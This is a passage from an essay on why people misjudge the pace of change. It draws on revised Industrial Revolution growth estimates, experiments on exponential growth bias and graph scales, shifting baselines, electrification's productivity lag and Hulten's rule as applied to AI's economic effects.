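The differences look small but add up over 70 years. On Deane and Cole's rates, income per head roughly doubled between 1760 and 1830. On Crafts's rates, it rose by only a quarter, and by 7 percent in the first 40 years. If Crafts is right, living standards had hardly improved by the 1790s, so ordinary people then were not overlooking a great improvement. When Smith died in 1790, there had been even less improvement to notice.

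One reason for the revision was that earlier researchers had given too much weight to a few fast-growing industries. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) describes this problem in Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial output. Hoffmann had figures for industries that made up 56 percent of output. To represent the whole, he increased the weight of each in proportion, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. But these two had grown much faster than the industries he had no figures for.

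Suppose fast industries make up 10 percent of output and grow by 8 percent a year, while the rest grow by 1 percent. Total growth is then 0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.7 percent. Dividing the fast industries' weight by 0.56 raises it to about 18 percent and raises calculated total growth to 2.25 percent, almost a third too high. Crafts and Harley avoided this error by increasing only the weights of industries other than cotton and iron.

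Deane and Cole's estimates had other problems. For the early 19th century, they adjusted money incomes for changing prices with an index that Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, considers inappropriate. An index that exaggerates a fall in prices makes real output seem to grow faster than it did. For agriculture, they assumed that each person ate the same amount of corn even when incomes and prices changed. The revision did not lower every figure. Crafts's growth rate for industrial output between 1760 and 1800 is 1.96 percent a year, higher than Deane and Cole's 1.24.

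Newer research, which adds up the output of individual industries, farm products and services, has mostly confirmed the slower picture. Crafts finds that growth accelerated slowly, without the sudden take-off that the economist W. W. Rostow described. He now estimates that labour productivity grew by 0.29 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, compared with 1.3 percent in estimates from around 1980.

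Mokyr uses simple arithmetic to show how dramatic inventions can coexist with slow overall growth. Suppose modern industries produce 10 percent of output and grow by 4 percent a year, while the traditional economy grows by 1 percent. At first the whole economy grows by 1.3 percent. After ten years the rate has risen only to 1.39 percent, and the modern sector needs 74 years to match the traditional one in size. An observer in 1780 would have greatly overestimated the change in the whole economy by watching only cotton, or missed the sector that was going to take over by watching only the total.

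Javier Cuenca disputed the low estimates. He argued that cotton prices fell faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley had assumed, so output of cotton goods must have grown faster. His figures would raise overall growth between 1760 and 1801 from about 1 percent a year to 1.4 percent. According to Mokyr, the economy would then have been 75 percent larger by 1801 instead of 49 percent. Since the population grew by about 40 percent, income per head would have risen by 25 percent instead of 6. Crafts and Harley rejected Cuenca's price series. Two centuries later, the estimated rise in living standards still depends heavily on which cotton prices historians use.

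Other historians reject the idea of an industrial revolution. Katigbak notes in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* that Rondo Cameron called the name "grossly misleading", partly because machinery had improved slowly and continuously. Jonathan Clark wrote in 1986 that "historians have been chasing a shadow". This goes too far, because national income is only one measure. Britain's population tripled between 1750 and 1850, and in some regions the landscape and people's occupations changed almost completely. Crafts and Harley themselves still describe a genuine industrial revolution in Britain's economic and social structure.

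### The automation alarm of the 1960s

Americans made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, when many expected computers to soon abolish most work. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories argued that such machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They expected the old way of distributing wealth to break down, because most people got their income from a job. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

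Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress the same year. In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission agreed that technical change had sped up. Output per hour had grown by about 2 percent a year in the decades up to the end of the Second World War and by about 3 percent since, though much of the increase came from farming. But the commission found no sharp break in technical progress and did not expect one in the next ten years.

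The commission blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade mainly on weak demand. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and the workforce by 1.5 percent, the economy has to grow by about 4.5 percent to keep unemployment from rising. When demand grows more slowly than that, people lose their jobs even if technology is advancing at its usual pace. The commission did not deny that machines could ruin particular workers and towns. It rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but shared some of its remedies, recommending public jobs and a minimum family income.

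Employment data soon supported the commission's view. US unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, and the number of people with jobs rose by more than eight million. A large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War also increased demand, which makes this evidence less conclusive. Still, if machines had been about to make most labour unnecessary, such a boom in employment should have been impossible. The signatories were right that computers would spread to almost every kind of work, but they misjudged how soon and underestimated how many new jobs people would find.

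### Why change seems to accelerate

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck tried to explain why people in modern times so often feel that history is speeding up. In *Futures Past* (1979) he distinguished the "space of experience", what people remember or have learned from others, from the "horizon of expectation", what they think may happen. For a peasant who farmed much as his grandparents had, the two were nearly identical, and old people's advice was useful. Koselleck argued that they diverged in Europe between about 1750 and 1850, when people began to expect a future unlike anything in the past and history no longer seemed to offer reliable examples.

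The sociologist Hartmut Rosa developed this idea in *Social Acceleration* (2005). He describes the present as the period for which past experience is still a dependable guide, and he thinks this period has been shrinking. In traditional societies, sons usually took up their fathers' occupations. Later, people chose their own but kept them for life. Now people may have to change occupations several times, so what they learned at 20 may no longer help them at 40.

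Rosa separates this faster social change from faster technology and from a faster pace of life. The distinction is useful because people can feel rushed without society changing much. Someone who can write an email in half the time a letter took, but has to write four times as many, spends twice as long on correspondence. They will feel that everything is going faster, although they are still just answering messages. A sense of acceleration is therefore poor evidence of how much has changed. That sense also appeared early. Koselleck thinks people stopped expecting the future to resemble the past during a century when, by Crafts's figures, income per head in Britain grew very slowly for much of the time.

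On Koselleck and Rosa's accounts, people may overestimate change as well as underestimate it, because both errors can grow when the past becomes a less reliable guide. The classical economists trusted experience, since every earlier period of growth had ended, and they underestimated the coming change. *The Triple Revolution* overestimated it by dismissing the evidence that earlier machines had not caused lasting mass unemployment. It helps to ask whether the reason for an old pattern still applies. Growth had always ended because it depended on land, and by 1817 the British economy was escaping that limit.

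### The cases people remember

People mostly remember the changes that turned out to be large, so the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that experts usually fail to recognise great changes, or that those who doubt the importance of AI are making the same mistake. Suppose that 100 new technologies attract great hopes and ten of them transform society. Experts with no special insight dismiss 60 of the 100, including six of the ten important ones. A historian who studied only those ten would find that the experts had missed most of the great changes. Yet 54 of their 60 dismissals were correct, and a technology they dismissed had the same one-in-ten chance of success as any other.

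A fair test would include technologies that disappointed people. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Anyone who doubted him was right, but few historians of technology celebrate the doubters. Historians also choose which witnesses to quote with hindsight. They quote Colquhoun's astonishment at British manufactures partly because the growth continued. If it had ended in 1820, as many people feared, they might now cite his words as an example of wartime enthusiasm.

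These cases also can't show whether people judge change less accurately when it is faster. The Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards, and people still misjudged it badly, so large errors don't require fast change. The 1960s differed from the 1790s in far more than speed, including the quality of economic statistics. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers have to show people the same kind of growth at different rates and compare their mistakes.

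## How well do people perceive fast growth and gradual change?

Psychologists have measured how people judge growth since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, researchers show people part of a growth curve and ask where it leads. When growth is exponential, most people guess too low, an error called exponential growth bias. Other researchers have studied changes so gradual that people get used to them. Nearly all of this work deals with number puzzles, epidemics, fish or the weather, so its results may not carry over to AI.

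### Continuing a series of numbers

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on how people judge fast growth in 1975. They gave people five yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the value would be five years later. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the series should reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth.

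Exponential growth takes the form e^(bx), where x is time and b determines how fast the quantity grows. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people answered as if the growth were α·e^(βbx), where β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. Someone who judges growth correctly has a β of 1. Three years later, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers put α at 1 or slightly more and β typically below 0.2.

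A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. A person with β = 0.2 and α = 1 would judge that it had grown by a factor of 64^0.2, or about 2.3, as if it doubled only every 20 months. This example doesn't measure how people judge AI, because its β comes from people who continued number series on paper, and β varies with how growth is presented. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report a β of about 0.2 for numbers but 0.04 for graphs. At 0.04, 64-fold growth would look like an increase of 18 percent.

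With α = 1, the formula also implies that the error depends only on how much a quantity grows in total, because b and x matter only through their product. To a person with β = 0.2, 64-fold growth looks like 2.3-fold growth whether it takes two years or twenty. Faster growth still leads to a larger error over a fixed period, because the quantity grows more. If a quantity doubles in two years, the same person sees an increase of 15 percent and misses 85 percent of the real increase. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, and the person misses 98 percent of the increase.

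Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether speed by itself affects judgement. They split 58 psychology students into three groups, gave them all the same sets of five numbers, and told one group that the numbers covered three years, another five and the third seven. Each student then predicted the value after another period of the same length. The stated period made no significant difference to the predictions. This result doesn't support the idea that speed by itself distorts judgement, but it is weak evidence because the groups were small and the students only read about the periods rather than experiencing them.

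Seeing more data points did not help either. In the same experiment, some students saw a rise described by three numbers, others by five or seven. Those who saw three gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, which brought them closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when more values fill the same range. But the students who saw fewer numbers were no more sensitive to the rate of growth, just more willing to name a large number. Someone who follows every small AI release could conceivably underestimate the total change more than someone who checks once a year, but the experiment did not test that.

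People do much better when the same process appears as a decline. If prices rise exponentially, for example, the amount of petrol a dollar buys falls exponentially. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series and found that the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of the students came close to the correct answers. A falling series makes most of its drop early, and the answer has to lie between the last number and zero, which leaves less room for a large mistake.

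In a second experiment, 27 students looked at 72 graphs, each with one curve that grew steeper and one that flattened out. Both curves would reach the edge of the graph at the same time, but the students expected the flattening one to get there first in 67 percent of their answers. They underestimated how much the steepening curve would grow after its slow start.

### Is the "correct" answer correct?

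Researchers have cited the 1975 experiment hundreds of times, and more often since the coronavirus pandemic began. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the experiment "seriously flawed" and says it shows how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. He urges researchers to read it critically before citing it.

How inaccurate people's guesses seem depends on which answer counts as correct. Curves other than an exponential also fit 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The simplest polynomial through all five points, which uses powers of x up to the fourth, reaches only 4,353 five years later, a fifth of the exponential answer. Someone who found this curve would count among the 90 percent who guessed far too low. Rounding also matters. The exact first two values are about 2.7 and 7.4, but participants saw 3 and 7. Someone who took the growth factor from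 those rounded numbers would multiply by 2.33 each year and get about 10,200, which is also less than half of the "correct" answer.

The psychologist Gregory Jones had suggested years earlier that people's judgements follow polynomials. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) argues that this explains people's errors about rising prices better than Wagenaar's model does. Wagenaar and Timmers had already tested an earlier version of his idea. For one of their series, the simplest polynomial gives 737 if a person sees three numbers, 2,625 with five and 4,035 with seven, so answers should have risen as people saw more numbers, but they fell. This is evidence against the polynomial as a description of how those students made their judgements, though it does not make the exponential the only reasonable answer.

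But the choice of curve does not explain most of the mistakes. Two thirds of the participants in 1975 answered below about 2,200, roughly half of what even the polynomial gives. Later experimenters also avoided the problem by telling people exactly how fast the quantity was growing.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities a scenario in which 974 people had caught a disease. They ran the study on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and most of its shops had closed because of the coronavirus. They left out students of mathematics, science and engineering and asked the rest not to use calculators. Some students learned that cases grew by 26 percent a day, others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The students also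 considered slower growth of 9 percent a day, or a doubling every eight days. Half estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The table shows the median answers, meaning that half of the students answered higher and half lower.

| What the students estimated | Correct answer | Median when told the growth rate | Median when told the doubling time |
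|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the disease | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days gained by slowing the disease | 50 | 60 | 50 |

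Students did much better when they knew the doubling time instead of the growth rate. For fast growth, 90 percent of those who knew the growth rate guessed too few cases, compared with 67 percent of those who knew the doubling time. In the 1975 model with α = 1, the median guesses of these two groups correspond to a β of about 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. A person with a β of 0.8 would judge a 64-fold increase to be about 28-fold, much closer than the 2.3-fold in the earlier illustration. If these results carry over to AI, people who hear that a trend doubles every four months will probably judge its growth better than that illustration suggests.

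The table also helps separate the effect of growth speed from that of total growth. Over 30 days, the students' errors were much larger for the fast-growing disease. When they were given growth rates, their median answer was 39 percent of the correct one for the slow disease and 1.5 percent for the fast one. But the fast disease also grew about 1,000-fold in that time, compared with 13-fold for the slow one, so either speed or total growth could explain the larger errors.

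In the questions about time, cases rise from 974 to a million in both scenarios, so the amount of growth is the same. The students did no worse with the fast disease. Among those given the growth rate, 42 percent overestimated the time to reach a million in the fast scenario, compared with 54 percent in the slow one. Among those given doubling times, the figures were 21 and 28 percent. This fits the 1975 model, which implies that the amount of growth causes the errors. It is not conclusive, because the correct answer for the fast disease was 30 days, and a month is an obvious guess for someone with no idea.

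The students had even more difficulty when the rate of growth changed. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) compared each student's estimate of the cases avoided by slowing a disease with the difference between that student's own estimates of cases under fast and slow growth. In theory, the two should be equal. Among students who estimated avoided cases first, the estimates averaged about 37 percent of the difference when the disease's spread was described with growth rates and 14 percent with doubling times. They underestimated the effect of slower growth by more than their other mistakes can explain. People might underestimate a speed-up in AI progress for the same reason, since it is the reverse of a slowdown, but Schonger and Sele asked only about slowdowns.

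### Knowing about the bias is not enough

Most of these students knew that people underestimate exponential growth, yet most had guessed too low themselves. When Schonger and Sele asked how the other participants had answered the fast-growth question, 83 percent of those given growth rates and 91 percent of those given doubling times thought that most had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele compare this to an optical illusion, which persists even when someone knows about it. Their question was about other people, so some students may have recognised the bias in general but considered themselves exceptions.

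Warnings had more effect in the United States the same month. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, participants estimated the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average estimates formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent.

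This experiment is closer than the others to the question of judging social change, because people were estimating something that was happening around them and dominated the news. Participants overestimated the size of the outbreak at the start of the week, which made them underestimate its growth. This error was larger among conservatives than liberals, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump's dismissive remarks about the virus. However, some participants may not have known the daily figures, and someone who guesses similar numbers for every day will understate growth.

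In the second experiment, half of the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. The warning made their estimates more accurate but did not remove the bias. In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half had to write down an estimate for every third day along the way. Their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who estimated only the final number.

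Wagenaar and Sagaria had also asked people to work year by year, but this had no effect on β. Steps may have helped in the later experiment because each three-day step matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number. The 1975 participants had to find the growth factor first, and they used the same wrong one at every step. Breaking growth into steps probably helps only when people already know what to do at each step.

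Both remedies also made participants more supportive of social distancing, so the bias can affect political opinions. Lammers and colleagues think the warnings worked because the virus was frightening and constantly in the news, while most earlier attempts to correct the bias had used dull examples. But Schonger and Sele's review of such attempts found that teaching people about the bias sometimes reduces it and sometimes hardly changes it.

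Mathematical training is not a reliable protection either. Lammers and colleagues cite research in which the people who knew least about exponential growth, and always assumed growth was linear, were especially confident in their forecasts, which gives them little reason to look for help.

A low estimate can be reasonable, because real growth rarely stays exponential. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the processes they mention eventually run into limits and may follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A student who expected the epidemic to run out of people to infect might have given a low number for a good reason. Wagenaar and Timmers tried to prevent this by telling participants to assume that nothing would hold the growth back, but nobody can guarantee that for a real technology. Someone who predicts slower progress in AI than the trend implies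 may have misjudged the curve or may expect it to flatten, and we can't tell which from the prediction alone. The participants who estimated past coronavirus cases could not have been allowing for a future slowdown, because the growth had already happened.

### What graphs do to the eye

Most people see growth curves in news graphs. On the usual linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by the same number, for example from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

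Plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic scale should help people judge it, since the curve becomes a straight line and people are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in clouds of points, and they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each predicted the course of 20 epidemic curves. They underestimated growth most on linear scales and when the epidemic was already well advanced. They did much better on logarithmic scales.

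But other researchers had found that logarithmic graphs confuse people, including professional ecologists. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, thought the results might conflict because the studies gave people different tasks. They showed 95 students in Lithuania graphs of imaginary coronavirus data for three countries. Half the students saw a linear scale and half a logarithmic one, and everyone answered questions about what the graph showed and what would happen next.

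Which scale worked better depended on the question. When students had to read the number of new cases on a certain day, 86 percent answered correctly from the linear graph and only 42 percent from the logarithmic one. Many of those who misread the logarithmic graph chose 500 for a point halfway between 100 and 1,000, which on that scale is about 300. When students had to say which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96 percent were right with the logarithmic graph and 60 percent with the linear one.

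Logarithmic graphs can also make people overestimate. When the students predicted the exact number of cases on day 10, they guessed too low from the linear graph and too high from the logarithmic one. Ciccione and colleagues had found similar overestimates, but only when the points lay exactly on the curve, with no random scatter, or noise. Data on technology are usually noisy, so this error may matter less in practice.

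Half of the Lithuanian students studied computer science and half foreign languages. The computer scientists were more confident, but at first they did no better. Then everyone saw two slides explaining how to read their graph. On the linear scale, where the correct prediction for day 10 was 640 cases, the language students' average rose from 282 to 406 and the computer scientists' from 414 to 615. Mathematical knowledge helped once the slides had prompted students to use it. The students answered the same questions about the same data again right away, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit would last or whether it would extend to other graphs.

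### When people get used to change

Even a person who understands growth perfectly needs a starting point to measure it from. In a short 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field regarded the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. By the time the next generation began, the stocks had shrunk, and the smaller stocks became the new normal. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome".

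If a fish stock falls from 100 to 50 during one career and from 50 to 25 during the next, each generation records a loss of half, and neither records the total loss of three quarters. Pauly described this problem without measuring it, but his essay led many others to look for it in their own fields.

Baselines can also shift much faster than from one generation to the next. In a 2019 study, Frances Moore and colleagues used more than two billion social media posts from the United States to measure how often people wrote about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season. People commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come mostly from the period between two and eight years earlier. But hot or cold weather that no longer drew comment still made the tone of people's posts more negative, so they had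 not simply become comfortable with it.

Unlike exponential growth bias, this kind of baseline can make faster change easier to notice. Suppose people always compare the present with five years ago. If something changes by one unit a year for 50 years, they notice a change of 5 units and miss the other 45. If the same 50 units arrive within ten years, they notice 25 and miss 25. This advantage disappears if people adjust after a certain number of experiences instead of years, because faster change would then move the baseline sooner. Moore and colleagues' results on repeated exposure make this plausible, and somebody who uses an AI system every day gets a lot of exposure in a short time. But the two-to-eight-year figure for weather can't be applied to AI.

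How a gradual change is presented also affects how large it seems. In experiments published in 2025, Grace Liu and colleagues showed some participants a town's winter temperatures over many years and showed others whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same warming trend, but people who saw the lake data thought that climate change had a larger impact. Further experiments suggested that they perceived a sudden break in the lake's yes-or-no data, even though the climate had changed gradually.

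Many reports about AI also present gradual improvement as yes-or-no events. A system's score may rise a little with every version, but headlines appear when it passes an exam or solves a famous problem. If the effect carries over to AI, such headlines make progress seem larger and more sudden than a curve of the same scores would. People's judgement would not necessarily be more accurate as a result. Liu and colleagues asked how large an impact seemed, which has no correct answer, so they could show that the two displays produced different impressions but not which impression was better.

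### The AI effect

The clearest example of a shifting baseline in AI may be the "AI effect", in which many people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck described this pattern in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. Chess is the usual example. Many people long considered it one of the highest tests of the mind, but after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could easily say that the machine had merely calculated.

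Andrew Blumberg's doubts about the mathematical value of the Jacobian counterexample and Altman's remark about paragraphs and novels may be similar cases. But these are anecdotes, which people usually choose because they fit the argument.

It can also be reasonable to change one's mind about what a test shows. People who play chess well tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, so chess ability in a person is evidence of those other abilities. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so its victory showed that a machine could win without them. Observers had good reason to give chess less weight after that, but they would be mistaken to forget that the task had once seemed out of reach.

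In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported an experiment in which people who had read about advances in AI rated traits they considered distinctively human, such as morality and personality, as more essential to being human than did people who had not. So news about AI can change what people value in themselves, and this is one of the few findings here from research about AI. But the finding does not show that people downgrade a task after a machine has solved it. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people how much intelligence a task requires before and after they learn that a machine can do it.

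When people judge how much AI has changed society, how they define intelligence matters less than which technologies they leave out. Someone who no longer thinks of automatic translation, spam filters and speech recognition as AI will underestimate how much AI has already changed everyday life, even if they are right that none of these systems is very intelligent.

### Too much change to take in

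People may also have trouble judging change when too much of it happens at once. In his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that people can cope with only so much change in a given time, and that beyond this limit they suffer stress and confusion and make worse decisions. If so, rapid change would directly impair people's judgement, whether they overestimated or underestimated the change.

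Toffler relied partly on medical research. In the 1960s the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe drew up a scale that gave points for events such as a divorce, a new job or a house move. People with high scores fell ill more often afterwards. This supports the idea that a lot of change at once is hard on people, but the connection was fairly weak, and most of the events were personal rather than changes in society such as a new kind of software. A higher risk of illness also does not show that someone has misjudged how much society is changing.

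The economics blogger Noah Smith suggests almost the opposite. In *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (Noahpinion, 2023), he proposes that people "ward off future shock by minimizing the scale and extent of the changes" they live through. He barely notices changes from one year to the next, and those he does notice usually seem small and fun. But he is stunned when he compares the present with his childhood in 1990.

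Smith disagrees with two other economists. Tyler Cowen wrote that people alive today had seen no truly radical technological change. Paul Krugman pointed out in 2011 that a kitchen from 1957 was much like his own, while one from 1918 relied on a horse-drawn wagon to deliver the ice. Smith replies that the important changes since 1990 happened outside the kitchen. People now use their phones even at dinner with friends, and many couples meet through apps. Hardly anyone with a working phone gets lost, and questions that once required a trip to the library take seconds to answer.

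Krugman and Smith may both be describing their examples accurately. Krugman looked at household equipment, and Smith looked at how people spend their time and find information. Someone who judges how much life has changed by looking around a kitchen will reach a different answer from someone who looks at a phone, even if neither misjudges the speed of change.

Smith bases his psychological claim on his own memory, which is weak evidence about people in general. People can fail to notice gradual change without trying to ward off shock. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether people play down threatening changes more than equally large but harmless ones. In the introduction to a later repost, Smith writes that AI is changing the world so quickly that "it's easy to feel a lot of future shock right now". Whatever kept him from noticing the change smartphones brought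 seems to work less well for him with AI.

Toffler and Smith could both be partly right. The people in Moore and colleagues' study stopped remarking on unusual temperatures but still suffered from them. Similarly, people might feel the strain of constant change from AI while saying that life is much the same. A survey about stress and a survey about how much has changed would then give opposite impressions of the same population.

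## Why does technical progress reach daily life and the statistics late?

People may also notice little change because little has reached them yet. Firms have to adopt a new capability, and usually reorganise their work around it, before it can affect anyone's income. Statisticians can record more output only once firms use the capability to make existing goods more cheaply or sell something new. Each step takes time, and a technology can stall at any of them. The electric motor took about 40 years to complete them all.

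### Electric motors in American factories

In the 1880s a typical American factory drew all its power from one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

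Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. But owners at first just replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts. The mill could now use cheap power from a dam upriver, but people inside worked much as before.

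The economic historian Paul David (1990) made electrification the best-known example of a technology that spread slowly. In 1900, two decades after the first practical light bulbs and power stations, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machines (David, quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Both shares took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

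By then engineers had begun to give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why this mattered more than the savings in fuel. Without overhead shafts, factories did not need such heavy walls, so companies could build light, single-storey plants and arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

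Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly. Total factor productivity, the ratio of output to the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about 30 years. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Factories were slow to switch to electricity partly because most of those built for steam still worked, and it did not pay to tear them down. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from small local plants. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, one industry at a time.

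Statistics from 1919 would have misled anyone trying to judge whether electricity mattered. Electric motors already supplied just over half of all factory power, yet by Devine's figures manufacturers got only about half as much output from each unit of capital as in 1879. By 1929, output per unit of capital was 52 percent higher than in 1919. So the lack of a measured gain, even after widespread adoption, did not mean that the gain would stay small.

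But electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices within a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright think electrification and these labor changes together produced the surge, so we can't infer a fixed delay for new technologies from electrification.

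### Solow's remark and the J-curve

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David responded in his article to this puzzle, which became known as the Solow paradox. He argued that it was too early to be disappointed, because an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's light bulb as people in 1990 were from the first microprocessor.

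Events soon supported him. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s, then a percentage point faster between 1995 and 1998. But from 2007 to 2019 the rate was back at 1.5 percent, even though people had far better computers than in 1998.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) proposes a more precise explanation of the delay, in which firms that adopt a broadly useful technology first spend heavily on training, new procedures and reorganisation. This spending is an investment because it pays off later, but national accounts mostly fail to record it.

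Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year away from their normal work, learning a new AI system and redesigning how the company handles orders. Output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the ten had built a machine worth $1 million, statisticians would have counted it as output and measured no fall in productivity. The redesigned procedures may be worth as much as the machine, but statisticians don't count them as output.

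The next year all 100 employees return to normal work and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22 percent from its low point, although output is only 10 percent higher than at the start. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off. On a graph, the dip and steep rise look like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the true level of total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. This implies that the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The correction is modest and comes mainly from software. The effect of AI was still small when they wrote.

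Disappointed investors can also use the J-curve as an excuse. If the ten employees had spent their year on a system that never worked, output would have fallen by the same 10 percent. In the first year, a productivity figure can't show whether a company is building something valuable or wasting its money.

### Hulten's rule

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how savings in one part of an economy add up to a gain for the whole. Applied to AI, his result says:

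gain in total productivity ≈ share of all costs that goes to the affected tasks × saving on those tasks

If AI helps with tasks that make up 5 percent of all costs in the economy and makes them 30 percent cheaper, it saves 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 percent of total costs. Total output rises only if people put the freed labour and equipment to some equally valuable use.

Impressive tools can have small economic effects because the tasks they speed up may account for only a small share of costs. A program that cuts the time for a task by 90 percent adds less than 0.1 percent to output if the task makes up a thousandth of all costs. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this kind of calculation in 2024 and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.7 percent over ten years, largely because he expected firms to find it profitable to use AI for only about 5 percent of tasks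 in that time.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismissed the most important effects in one sentence. It argues that AI could double the rate of productivity growth if it helps scientists make discoveries faster, while his calculation covers only savings on work that people already do. The calculation does have this gap, because a product that does not exist yet has no share in today's costs, so Hulten's rule gives it no weight. Early computers made up a tiny part of spending, and someone who had multiplied that part by the later fall in the price of computing would have predicted almost no gain in productivity.

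The rule works best for small changes, because a large change also alters the shares, but it is still a good check on bold claims about the next few years. Anyone who expects AI to raise output by 10 percent through cheaper work alone has to name tasks that make up, say, a third of all costs and explain how firms will save 30 percent on them.

### What output statistics leave out

Some effects of AI may never appear in output statistics. GDP adds up goods and services at their market prices, so a free chatbot counts only through its advertising or paying users. If someone asks the chatbot to check a rental contract instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300 even though the person is better off.

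In 2025 Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to estimate this missing value by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Their estimate for 2024 was $97 billion. People may misjudge such a hypothetical price, and the sum measures their benefit rather than production, so it can't simply be added to GDP. Even if it could, it would raise GDP by only about a third of a percent.

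Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. If an architect uses AI to design a more comfortable building for the same fee, statisticians will usually record no increase in output. They try to adjust the prices of computers and cars for quality, but this is much harder for legal advice or teaching.

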